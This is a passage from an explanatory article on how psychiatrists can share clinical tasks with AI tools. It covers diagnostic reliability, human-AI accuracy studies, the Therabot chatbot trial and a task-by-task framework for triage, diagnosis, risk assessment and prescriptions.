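# Psychiatrists working with AI: division of labour, shared values and patient safety

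## Psychiatric work and the AI tools now used in it

Psychiatry is the branch of medicine that deals with mental disorders such as depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and anxiety. Psychiatrists take histories, make diagnoses, judge whether a patient is in danger, prescribe drugs, provide or arrange psychotherapy, and often see the same patients for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do parts of this work. Some interview patients in trials. Others draft clinical notes, rank antidepressants or flag people at risk of suicide. In a pilot in one US state, an AI system renews prescriptions.

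### What sets psychiatry apart

Psychiatrists have almost nothing comparable to the blood test for diabetes. Apart from certain proteins that help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, meaning a biological sign that a laboratory or scanner can measure. A former member of the committee planning the next Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the handbook that defines psychiatric diagnoses in the United States, reaches this conclusion in Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026). About 30% of patients with depression have high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, but so do many people with other illnesses. The review *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* reports that biological differences between patients and healthy people tend to be modest, and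 that the two groups' values overlap widely. A doctor can therefore conclude little from one person's result. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, hopes to change this. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) sets out a structure with a place for biomarkers. For now, psychiatrists use blood tests mostly to rule out physical causes and check that drugs are safe.

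That leaves the interview as the main diagnostic instrument. Nobody can observe a delusion or a loss of pleasure directly, so the clinician infers it from what the patient says. *The epistemological role of empathy in psychopathological diagnosis* lists the conditions under which this inference holds: the patient must cooperate, speak sincerely, understand the questions, and be able to identify, recall and report experiences with reasonable accuracy. Mental illness can interfere with any of these. A patient with paranoid beliefs may distrust the interviewer, and one in a manic state may feel very well and report no problem. Even ordinary low mood interferes. Earlier research summarised in *Resemblance of Symptoms for Major Depression Assessed at Interview* found that a person's present mood affects whether they recall an earlier depressive episode.

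Doctors given identical information still disagree on diagnoses. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and picked a diagnosis from a list of 30. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.48. Two doctors would match by chance 13% of the time, so they gave the same diagnosis in about 55% of cases (0.13 + 0.48 × 0.87). Years of experience made no significant difference. The doctors matched a reference diagnosis, set by consensus among senior psychiatrists, 66% of the time. The figure was 94% for the bipolar case but only 37% to 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. Real consultations add further variation, because doctors ask different questions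 and patients disclose different things.

In radiology or eye disease, developers can usually score an AI system against a shared reference standard, a point that *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* makes about medical AI in general. In psychiatry, the reference is often another clinician's opinion. Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI's decision matches a reviewing clinician's. A system with high concordance, such as 90%, may have copied the clinician's mistakes. Success in radiology or oncology therefore does not simply carry over to psychiatry, as the German interview study *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice* also argues.

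The interview also begins treatment, because it starts to build the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician that includes agreement on goals and tasks. According to *Open-mindedness and phenomenological psychopathology*, skill in asking questions is central to both the diagnostic interview and this relationship. If software took over the questions, it might collect the same facts but leave the patient with a weaker relationship with the clinician, which a test of diagnostic accuracy would not detect.

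Some patients never asked for treatment. In most countries, doctors can legally detain and treat a person with severe mental illness without consent, usually when the illness endangers them or someone else. A wrong risk assessment can therefore deprive a patient of their liberty as well as harm their health. Patients know this, which gives some of them a reason to tell their doctors less.

### One patient's path through a clinic

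Suppose Joan, who is 46 and works in a warehouse office, has been low and sleepless for two months. Her family doctor has tried one antidepressant without success and writes a referral letter to a psychiatric outpatient clinic, where someone has to decide how soon to see her. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write replies to the text it is given, can summarise the letter and suggest how urgent the case is.

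At the first appointment the psychiatrist takes a history, asking about current symptoms, earlier episodes, physical illness, drugs and alcohol, family and work. At 29 Joan went through several weeks of little sleep, grand plans and heavy spending. She remembers it as a good time and does not bring it up. Part of this questioning could happen before the visit. *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026) describes interviews that patients complete at home with an avatar, an animated figure on a screen, alongside self-report scales. This would make the history more standardised, and the clinician could concentrate on the main complaint. An avatar can ask every patient about weeks of high energy and little sleep, but Joan might not recognise herself in the question.

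Those weeks suggest bipolar disorder, in which an antidepressant taken alone can set off mania. Joan's psychiatrist first has to get the full history. With it, a language model can propose a list of possible diagnoses, and so can most psychiatrists. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, nearly all the doctors recognised bipolar disorder when given the facts in writing.

The psychiatrist then assesses risk, asking Joan about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means, and what keeps her going. A prediction model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns patient data into a probability, may also contribute. In this case, it uses her health record to calculate the chance of a suicide attempt over the coming months.

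To choose a treatment, the clinic might use a decision-support system, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Many such systems contain a prediction model. A system might, for instance, estimate Joan's chance of recovery on each of several drugs, or warn that a drug interacts with something she already takes. Joan would rather put up with a tremor than gain weight, but the system will not take this into account unless somebody enters it.

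The psychiatrist then writes the note, or edits one that an AI scribe has drafted. The scribe transcribes the conversation from a microphone and uses a language model to compose the note. Other tools also draw on the note. Correll expects decision support to connect to the electronic health record, and if the draft leaves out what happened when Joan was 29, the record-based tools will lack it too.

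At follow-up visits, the psychiatrist checks whether the patient is better and whether the drug is causing harm. Once the patient is stable, most contacts are only for a repeat prescription every few months. These renewals are more than clerical work because a drug such as lithium requires regular checks of its blood level and of kidney function, and a routine request may be the first sign of a change in mood. An AI system at this step can ask screening questions and then either renew the drug or, when a set condition is met, hand the case to a human clinician, which is known as escalation.

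### Measuring depression

Follow-up, and nearly every trial of a depression treatment, relies on rating scales. Two of them recur throughout the research on AI.

The PHQ-9, or nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, is a form patients fill in themselves. Each item names a symptom, such as poor sleep or loss of interest, and the patient rates how often it has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27. By convention, 5 marks the start of mild depression, 10 of moderate, 15 of moderately severe and 20 of severe. The ninth item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so a clinic that sends out the form needs someone to look at the answer promptly.

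A clinician completes the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), usually after an interview. It has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 60. One item covers the sadness the patient reports, and another covers apparent sadness, which the rater judges from face, posture and voice. Software can score a PHQ-9 by adding up the answers, but scoring a MADRS requires it to make judgements, and a transcript gives it no information about the patient's face.

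Researchers use the PHQ-9 and the MADRS to define remission, meaning that symptoms have fallen to a low enough score. Common thresholds are below 5 on the PHQ-9 and 10 or below on the MADRS, though trials vary. Neither score is enough to make a diagnosis, since a patient could have the same total whether or not their depression is part of bipolar disorder.

### How the two kinds of model produce an output

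Developers build a prediction model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every fact about a patient becomes a number *x*, and each number gets a weight *b*. The model adds them up, *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ and so on, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. If Joan's data give *z* = −0.4, then *p* is about 0.40, meaning that roughly forty of every hundred past patients with that score recovered. More elaborate methods replace the sum with a more flexible calculation, but the output still describes people who resemble her in the recorded data. It can mislead if the clinic's patients differ from those in the original records, or if the decisive fact was never recorded.

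Researchers often evaluate such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disorder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that models built on national registers and genetic data have reached 0.71 to 0.82 for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and two developmental disorders. It cautions against treating these figures as evidence that the models are ready for clinical use, because they come from past data or from tests within the same research setting.

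A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Current models use the Transformer, a network design that can relate words far apart in a passage. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the Transformer's arrival a turning point for the field. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, and many products also let it look up information.

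This procedure does not guarantee that a probable sentence is true. Suppose Joan's record mentions lithium but gives no blood level. A model asked for a summary may supply a normal-looking value, because summaries of patients on lithium usually contain one. Developers call such errors hallucinations. A reader cannot detect them from the style, because the model writes false statements as confidently as true ones. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) caution in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* that people who consult these systems may mistake the output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. A psychiatrist can compare the draft with the record, but clinicians too are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not mention even when other evidence shows it.

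### What psychiatrists use today

The best recent figures for psychiatry come from a survey that the American Psychiatric Association ran between 10 January and 1 February 2026. More than 2,000 practising members in the United States and Canada replied. The association's infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), reports that 20% use AI for clinical note-taking and 12% for administrative tasks, while 40% have not used it in their practice. These figures replace the 26% and 16% given in the April press release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). The association corrected the data in June, according to a note on the survey's web page, *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026).

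The association gives the total number of respondents but does not say what number either set of percentages was calculated from. Both percentages fell by about a quarter, which could mean the denominator changed, but this is a guess. The June figures also seem to conflict with the statement, still on the web page, that most psychiatrists do not use AI. If 40% have never used it, 20% use it for notes and 12% use it for administration, at least 28% are in none of these groups. They may use it for something else or may have skipped the question.

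The two versions report the same attitudes. Among members, 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies, 38% thought it would make professionals more effective and 23% were uncertain. A majority saw a use for it in treating anxiety, depression and addiction, but 59% saw no use for it in treating eating disorders. Four in five were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, and 77% wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to clear mental health apps that use AI.

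Surveys of other groups give some sense of scale, although each asked a different question.

| Survey | Who replied | Use of AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association, January to February 2026 | More than 2,000 psychiatrists, US and Canada | 20% for note-taking, 12% for administration; 40% have not used it |
| American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), same weeks | 1,692 US physicians of all specialties | 72% use at least one of 17 listed applications |
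| Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students* | 1,077 Swedish psychologists and students | 30.5% use generative AI daily or weekly |

The physicians' survey's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers; without them, it is 72%. The survey also listed 17 applications, which prompts people to remember uses that a general question might miss, so the gap between 72% and the psychiatrists' figures probably overstates how far psychiatry lags. The Swedish survey also found that 44.6% of respondents had patients or clients who were using generative AI for their mental health.

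When psychiatrists want help from AI, they want it most with paperwork. In *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 134 Chinese psychiatrists to rank nine clinical tasks by how important AI was to each. Writing medical documents ranked first, just ahead of patient management and history-taking, and respondents expected less of AI in communication and psychotherapy. The sample was small and recruited over WeChat, but the American figures are consistent with this result.

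In a 2019 survey of 800 psychiatrists in 22 countries, cited in *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, only 4% believed AI could ever replace them in complex tasks. The practical question is which of the tasks in Joan's care psychiatrists can share with AI, and on what terms. The preference for starting with paperwork is a reasonable first answer, but it assumes that paperwork is separate from clinical judgement. In Joan's case, the note determines what information every later doctor and AI tool will have about the weeks when she was 29.

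## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

Clinics that bring in AI usually leave a clinician in charge of the result, believing that the two together will do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. It requires the clinician and the AI to make different mistakes, because neither will catch a mistake they share. The clinician also needs enough discernment, which is how often they pick the right answer when the two disagree.

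### Different mistakes: the Mannheim study

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians from three German hospitals on a central psychiatric task, turning an interview into a list of the patient's symptoms. The study, led from the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, Germany, used three filmed interviews of 24 to 33 minutes. One trained performer played all three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, and improvised the answers. The raters marked each of the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a checklist common in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or impossible to assess from the interview. Three senior psychiatrists who contribute to the AMDP manual agreed on the reference answers, taking about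 three hours per video. The clinicians watched the video and had 15 minutes afterwards to finish, while the models got only a transcript.

The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the reference on 72% of ratings. The clinicians averaged 68%, and individuals ranged from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 scored higher than the average clinician by two percentage points on depression, eight on mania and two on schizophrenia, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

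This is limited evidence that AI outperforms psychiatrists. Of the clinicians, 71% were doctors still in specialist training, and half of those who reported their experience had spent three years or less in psychiatry. There were only three interviews, all in German and with the same performer. The researchers also chose the best of ten models after testing them on these same interviews, which inflates the best model's score, and they describe the results as upper bounds. The Central Institute of Mental Health's press release, *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, adds that the figures concern single symptoms, not diagnoses. As a group, the clinicians did better than GPT-5.1. Their most common answer was right on 77% of the 300 ratings, with 69 errors against 84 for GPT-5.1. No clinic can have forty doctors rate every interview, but much of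 the clinicians' error here came from individual slips that colleagues would not have made.

Clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different kinds of errors. In 44 of the clinicians' 69 errors as a group, they marked a symptom as present or absent when the experts had judged that the interview did not give enough information to decide. GPT-5.1 was more cautious, and its most frequent error (28 of 84) was to call a symptom impossible to assess when the experts had marked it absent. Suppose nobody asks Joan about weeks of high energy. A clinician who filled such gaps would write that she has no history of mania. A model as cautious as GPT-5.1 would leave the question open, which is safer in her case, though a list full of open questions soon becomes tiresome to read.

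GPT-5.1's assessments were cautious partly because it had no visual information. Assessing nine of the 100 symptoms, including blunted affect (reduced emotional expression) and motor restlessness, depends on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these as impossible to assess in 17 of 27 instances and got all nine wrong for the patient with schizophrenia. Excluding them would have raised its accuracy on that interview from 60% to 66%.

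### How much discernment the clinician needs

The two accuracies, 72% for the AI and 68% for the clinician, are enough to work out what a clinician would have to add. This calculation assumes for now that the errors are independent and that each question has only two possible answers, so one side is right whenever they disagree. Both are right in 49% of judgements (0.72 × 0.68). Only the AI is right in 23% (0.72 × 0.32) and only the clinician in 19% (0.28 × 0.68), so they disagree in 42%. In the remaining 9%, both are wrong and nobody notices because they agree.

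If the clinician accepts every answer on which the two agree and has the last word on the rest, the accuracy of the pair is

*accuracy* = 0.49 + 0.42 × *d*

where *d* is the clinician's discernment. With perfect discernment the pair would reach 91%. To beat the AI alone, the clinician has to resolve more than about 55% of the disagreements correctly (0.23 / 0.42). A clinician who gave way to the AI every time would get exactly that share right, because the AI is right in 23 of every 42 disagreements. Tossing a coin would give 70%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI.

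Errors are rarely independent, though, because a vague answer from the patient is hard for both the psychiatrist and the AI to judge. Suppose their separate accuracies stay the same, but they are both wrong on the same 20% of judgements.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Only the AI right | 23% | 12% |
| Only the clinician right | 19% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 20% |
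| Highest accuracy the pair can reach | 91% | 80% |
| Discernment needed to beat the AI | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the pair if discernment is 70% | 78% | 74% |

The clinician now has fewer errors to catch and must be better at catching them. At a respectable discernment of 70%, the gain over the AI falls from six points to two.

The Mannheim data lie between the two columns. GPT-5.1 got 84 ratings wrong, including 30 that more than 70% of clinicians also got wrong, 23 that fewer than 30% got wrong, and 31 in between. These counts imply that the model and a typical clinician were both wrong on between 10% and 20% of all ratings.

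When a question has a third possible answer, two raters can disagree and both be wrong. This happened often in Mannheim. Lenz and colleagues formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians on paper and found that they disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Picking one of the two at random gave the right answer in 41% to 46% of these disputes, depending on the interview, compared with the 50% expected if one of the pair had always been right. So a psychiatrist who disagrees with an AI should go back to the patient or the recording, rather than only comparing the two answers.

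The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. It was right in 69% of disagreements for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians in the same role scored 63%, 68% and 59%, but there were only three to nine of them per interview. This was a retrospective simulation, and no clinician saw the model's answers. Still, the results suggest a use that relies less on anyone's discernment, in which two people judge first and the AI gives an opinion only where they disagree.

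### What experiments on human–AI pairs have found

A person working with AI often fails to outperform the better of the two working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

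The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and if they are right, people are worst at judging when to trust themselves on the tasks where the AI has the greatest advantage over them.

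Newer AI has not changed the overall result. The same three researchers now run a meta-analysis that AI agents update as studies appear. Its October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers about generative AI. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may change. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), however, people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

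Medicine fits the general pattern. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports that, across 15 studies, physicians with a language model were slightly more accurate than physicians without one (*g* = 0.20). It is less clear whether the physician adds anything to the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI collaborator, depending on who gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from the pairs. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

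One way around the problem is to combine the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses by formula, so that neither makes the final decision. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with physicians' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been accurate before. The mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone because physicians and models made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Setting the weights requires cases with known correct diagnoses, and psychiatry has few of these.

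It also matters whether clinicians tend to trust AI too little or too much. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) re-examines seven studies, mostly of scans and endoscopy videos, in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In three studies, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate than the doctors. The paper calls this a "dominance trap" and warns that a strong AI can weaken human correction. But its counts suggest that doctors in those four studies trusted the AI too little. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times, and showed automation bias, giving up a right answer for wrong advice, only 169 times. Having to answer first may have contributed, and doctors who see the AI's answer at the start could well err the other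 way.

Campagner and colleagues also prove that if the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and the clinician accepts every answer on which the two agree, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the clinician's overrides are right more than half the time. This is another form of the 55% threshold, and it is easier to check because a clinic has to follow up only the cases in which someone overruled the AI. That follow-up is difficult in psychiatry because it often ends in another clinician's opinion.

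### Giving each side its own tasks

In all these arrangements, the clinician and the AI do the same job. The alternative is to split it. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had used a fixed division. There are many ways to divide the work. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) sorted 113 papers on decisions made with language models into 17 patterns of roles. When they tried these patterns on clinical cases, the choice of role affected what the model produced.

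*The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tenets for dividing the work in psychiatry. The clinician keeps final authority over every clinical decision and remains accountable for it. Tasks are divided by suitability, so the AI analyses data and looks for patterns while the clinician does what calls for empathy and ethical deliberation. The tools must be transparent enough for the clinician to examine their reasoning. Clinicians use AI only within the therapeutic alliance and with the patient's informed consent. For a patient with depression, the AI would condense the record, laboratory results and questionnaires into a short brief, and the psychiatrist would spend the session on the patient's own account.

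The article makes an argument and contains no new data. The experiments on divided work give some support to its second tenet but are harder to reconcile with its first. If the AI is better at finding a pattern, a clinician with the final say on that pattern will lower accuracy unless the overrides are right more often than wrong. There are other reasons to keep a clinician in charge, since somebody has to be responsible for the decision and the clinician may know things that the AI was never told. But a clinic that gives clinicians the final say should not assume that this also improves accuracy. The evidence on the third tenet is mixed. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

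In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, an interview with the trade publication Psychiatric Times, Christoph Correll (2026) says AI should replace tasks, not people. Correll, the psychiatrist who described home interviews with an avatar, starts with the repetitive history-taking that wears clinicians out, and would have patients correct the avatar's summary themselves. For treatment, Correll describes a system that is not allowed to recommend anything while important facts are missing. It lists the questions that would fill the gap, such as whether the patient has liver problems or has ever been manic. Joan's psychiatrist would then see the question about mania before anyone prescribed a second antidepressant.

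Correll is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, a company that is developing such a system, so he is partly describing a product. The line between tasks and people is also less firm than it sounds, because a health service that hands over enough of a psychiatrist's tasks may decide that it needs fewer psychiatrists. Whoever runs the clinic decides whether the time saved goes to patients or to a longer appointment list.

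### Are empathy and judgement irreplaceable?

The augmented clinician model assumes that some of the work will always require a human. Ruan and colleagues distinguish between understanding another person's perspective, which AI can at best simulate, and feeling with that person, which AI cannot do because it has no biological basis for emotion. They call it a category error to treat a patient's bond with a chatbot as a therapeutic alliance, because an alliance requires two participants.

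Experts disagree about which tasks to give to AI, and some hold conflicting views themselves. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice*, a German study, is based on interviews with ten psychiatrists, four philosophers and a computer scientist in 2023 and 2024. One psychiatrist who specialises in dementia said that doctors always grasp something about a person through empathy, in direct contact, that no AI system can include in its calculations. But the psychiatrist could also well imagine algorithms doing better than doctors, because they lack doctors' emotional preferences. A specialist in depression claimed to recognise 80% of depressed patients as they walk through the door, and thought that a machine could learn this too. Another wanted to work out "how to prevent a nonsensical human intervention" where the AI's decision is better.

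A trial can test whether patients get better without a person who feels empathy for them, which is a separate question from whether an AI can feel empathy. The Mannheim study partly addresses the question of judgement. From words alone, the best models inferred symptoms about as well as junior clinicians, but they failed at what they could not see. A camera might change that, although Lenz and colleagues doubt that current models can read a patient's expression and movement reliably.

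The main evidence on empathy is the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built on a language model. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder through social media advertisements. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four. They used it for about six hours on average. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Therabot users in all three diagnostic and risk groups improved significantly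 more than people on the waiting list. They also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with outpatient therapists.

So people can form something that scores like an alliance with software, and can feel better after using it. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the conversations, because Therabot's users also got a daily reminder that somebody was treating them, while people on the waiting list got no attention and had no reason to expect to improve. The 51% is a change within one group, and some depression lifts without treatment. Nobody in the trial saw a human therapist, so the claim that the results match outpatient therapy relies on other studies. The trial also did not recruit people for psychosis or mania.

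According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. They made 13 such corrections, for example when the chatbot had given medical advice. They stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, or about 2,000 for every correction. That is a low rate, but staff had to read all the replies to find the 13. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team of people, and Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready "to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

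The claim that human empathy is irreplaceable is therefore too broad a basis for dividing tasks between psychiatrists and AI. For some people with depression or anxiety, a monitored chatbot seems better than waiting for care. There is no comparable evidence for patients with paranoia or those detained in hospital, and there is good reason to think that it matters whether a human treats them.

### Where psychiatrists are scarce

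Most of the studies so far compare AI with a clinician, but many people have no clinician. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's senior researcher, says the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Ruan and colleagues cite estimates that more than a billion people worldwide have a mental disorder, most of them without adequate support. Specialised assessments are even scarcer. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues tested 11 language models on 678 transcripts of interviews about early signs of psychosis, partly because only a specialist can interpret these interviews, which limits how many people a service can assess.

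An AI that is worse than a psychiatrist can still help someone who would otherwise get no care, provided it does more good than harm compared with waiting. Human review also limits how far AI can extend care. If a psychiatrist needs six minutes to check each AI-handled case, ten hours of checking a week cover a hundred patients, however many the AI could see. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, draws on the 2024 meta-analysis to argue that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that AI alone can already outperform humans assisted by the same AI on complex medical reasoning, though such tests cover only part of clinical practice.

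These are good arguments for giving AI particular tasks, but the Therabot figures weaken them as a case for an autonomous AI psychiatrist. Staff intervened 28 times for 106 users in eight weeks. At that rate, a provider who gave the chatbot to 1,600 patients would have to intervene about fifty times a week, and would also have to read the conversations to know when. Without the provider, nobody would respond to those fifty events. Ruan and colleagues also worry that apps with little testing will fill the gap first and that the market will then set the standard of care. Poor regions could be left with chatbots permanently while richer ones keep their psychiatrists.

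If psychiatrists' time is scarce, they should spend it on the tasks where a human makes the most difference. AI can work with less review on tasks where a mistake would show up early and do little damage.

### Four questions for any task

A clinic can sort its tasks by asking four things about each.

A task is safer to give to AI if someone can catch an error before it harms the patient. A psychiatrist who reads a draft note straight after the appointment is likely to notice a wrong dose. But if software wrongly ranks a referral as low priority, the error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

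If the clinic can undo a step, the AI can take it first and a person can check it afterwards. Otherwise, a person has to approve the step before it happens.

Whether to give a task to AI depends partly on whether it has the data the task requires. Data may be missing because the AI cannot see it, such as a patient's posture, or because nobody has recorded it, such as Joan's preference for a tremor over weight gain. If the AI lacks the fact that decides a case, higher average accuracy will not make up for it.

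Is the human contact itself the treatment? This applies to psychotherapy and, in part, to the diagnostic interview.

A clinician should do any task in which an error would go unnoticed and could not be undone, and the AI should at most be able to add a concern. The table applies the questions to Joan's path through the clinic.

| Task | Error seen in time? | Can be undone? | AI has the data? | Contact is treatment? | Who does it |
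|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the referral | Often not | Not if she worsens while waiting | Only the letter | No | AI may move her up the queue; only a clinician moves her down |
| Taking the history | Usually, at the visit | Yes | What she reports | In part | AI asks routine questions; the psychiatrist explores the answers |
| Proposing a diagnosis | Sometimes after months | In part | Not her manner or expression | In part | AI suggests possibilities; the psychiatrist decides |
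| Assessing suicide risk | No | No | In part | Yes | The clinician; AI may only add a warning |
| Choosing a drug | Within weeks | Mostly | Not her preferences, unless entered | In part | AI lists options and interactions; Joan and the psychiatrist choose |
| Writing the note | Yes, if someone reads it at once | Until others act on it | Most of it | No | AI drafts; the psychiatrist corrects and signs |
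| Renewing a stable prescription | Depends on the drug | Usually | Only with test results and current symptoms | Rarely | AI, for low-risk drugs, with escalation |

The table's rules for referrals and suicide risk are one-way because one kind of error does more harm than the other. If the AI wrongly moves Joan up the queue, a clinician loses some time, but if it wrongly moves her down, she waits with an illness that may be getting worse. The drawback of one-way rules is that a system that can only add warnings will add too many unless someone limits them, and clinicians stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

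History-taking is the least obvious case. An AI could do nearly all of it judging by the first three questions, but the fourth is the reason to hold back, and its answer varies between patients. Someone who is ashamed of drinking may tell an avatar more than they would tell a doctor. But Joan might answer "no" to an avatar's question about high energy, and only a psychiatrist who noticed something in how she talked about being 29 would ask again. A sensible division is for the AI to ask the standard questions, so that the psychiatrist has enough time to ask those specific to each patient.

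The note scores well on all four questions, which supports psychiatrists' preference for starting with paperwork. But an error in the note can be fully undone only before someone relies on it. Once a colleague or another AI tool has relied on a note that omits a manic episode, correcting the note does not reverse any resulting prescription.

The answers also depend on the clinic. Utah is piloting prescription renewals by an AI system, and the case for this is fairly strong when the drug is a common antidepressant and the patient has been well for two years. Lithium is different because it requires laboratory tests. An AI that cannot read the results should pass every lithium request to a person. If the clinic gives the AI access to the results, it can at least separate the requests with normal results from the rest, so that the psychiatrist can start with the patients whose levels have changed.

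## Taking the history and proposing a diagnosis

Psychiatrists and computer scientists at Johns Hopkins, a US university hospital, are developing a chatbot called PhippsBot to take over part of the history-taking. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026), it will question new patients by text and write a report for the psychiatrist to read before the first interview, or intake, which can take several hours. Jacob Taylor, one of the psychiatrists developing it, says it does not give advice, make decisions, prescribe or act as a therapist.

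These limits keep PhippsBot away from treatment, but a question it fails to ask can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### A supervised interview, step by step

The best-documented supervised AI interviews before real appointments come from primary care. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's language-model system, with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston practice. They excluded mental health complaints because nobody had yet tested AMIE on them. A psychiatric clinic could follow the same steps with Joan, but would have to change some.

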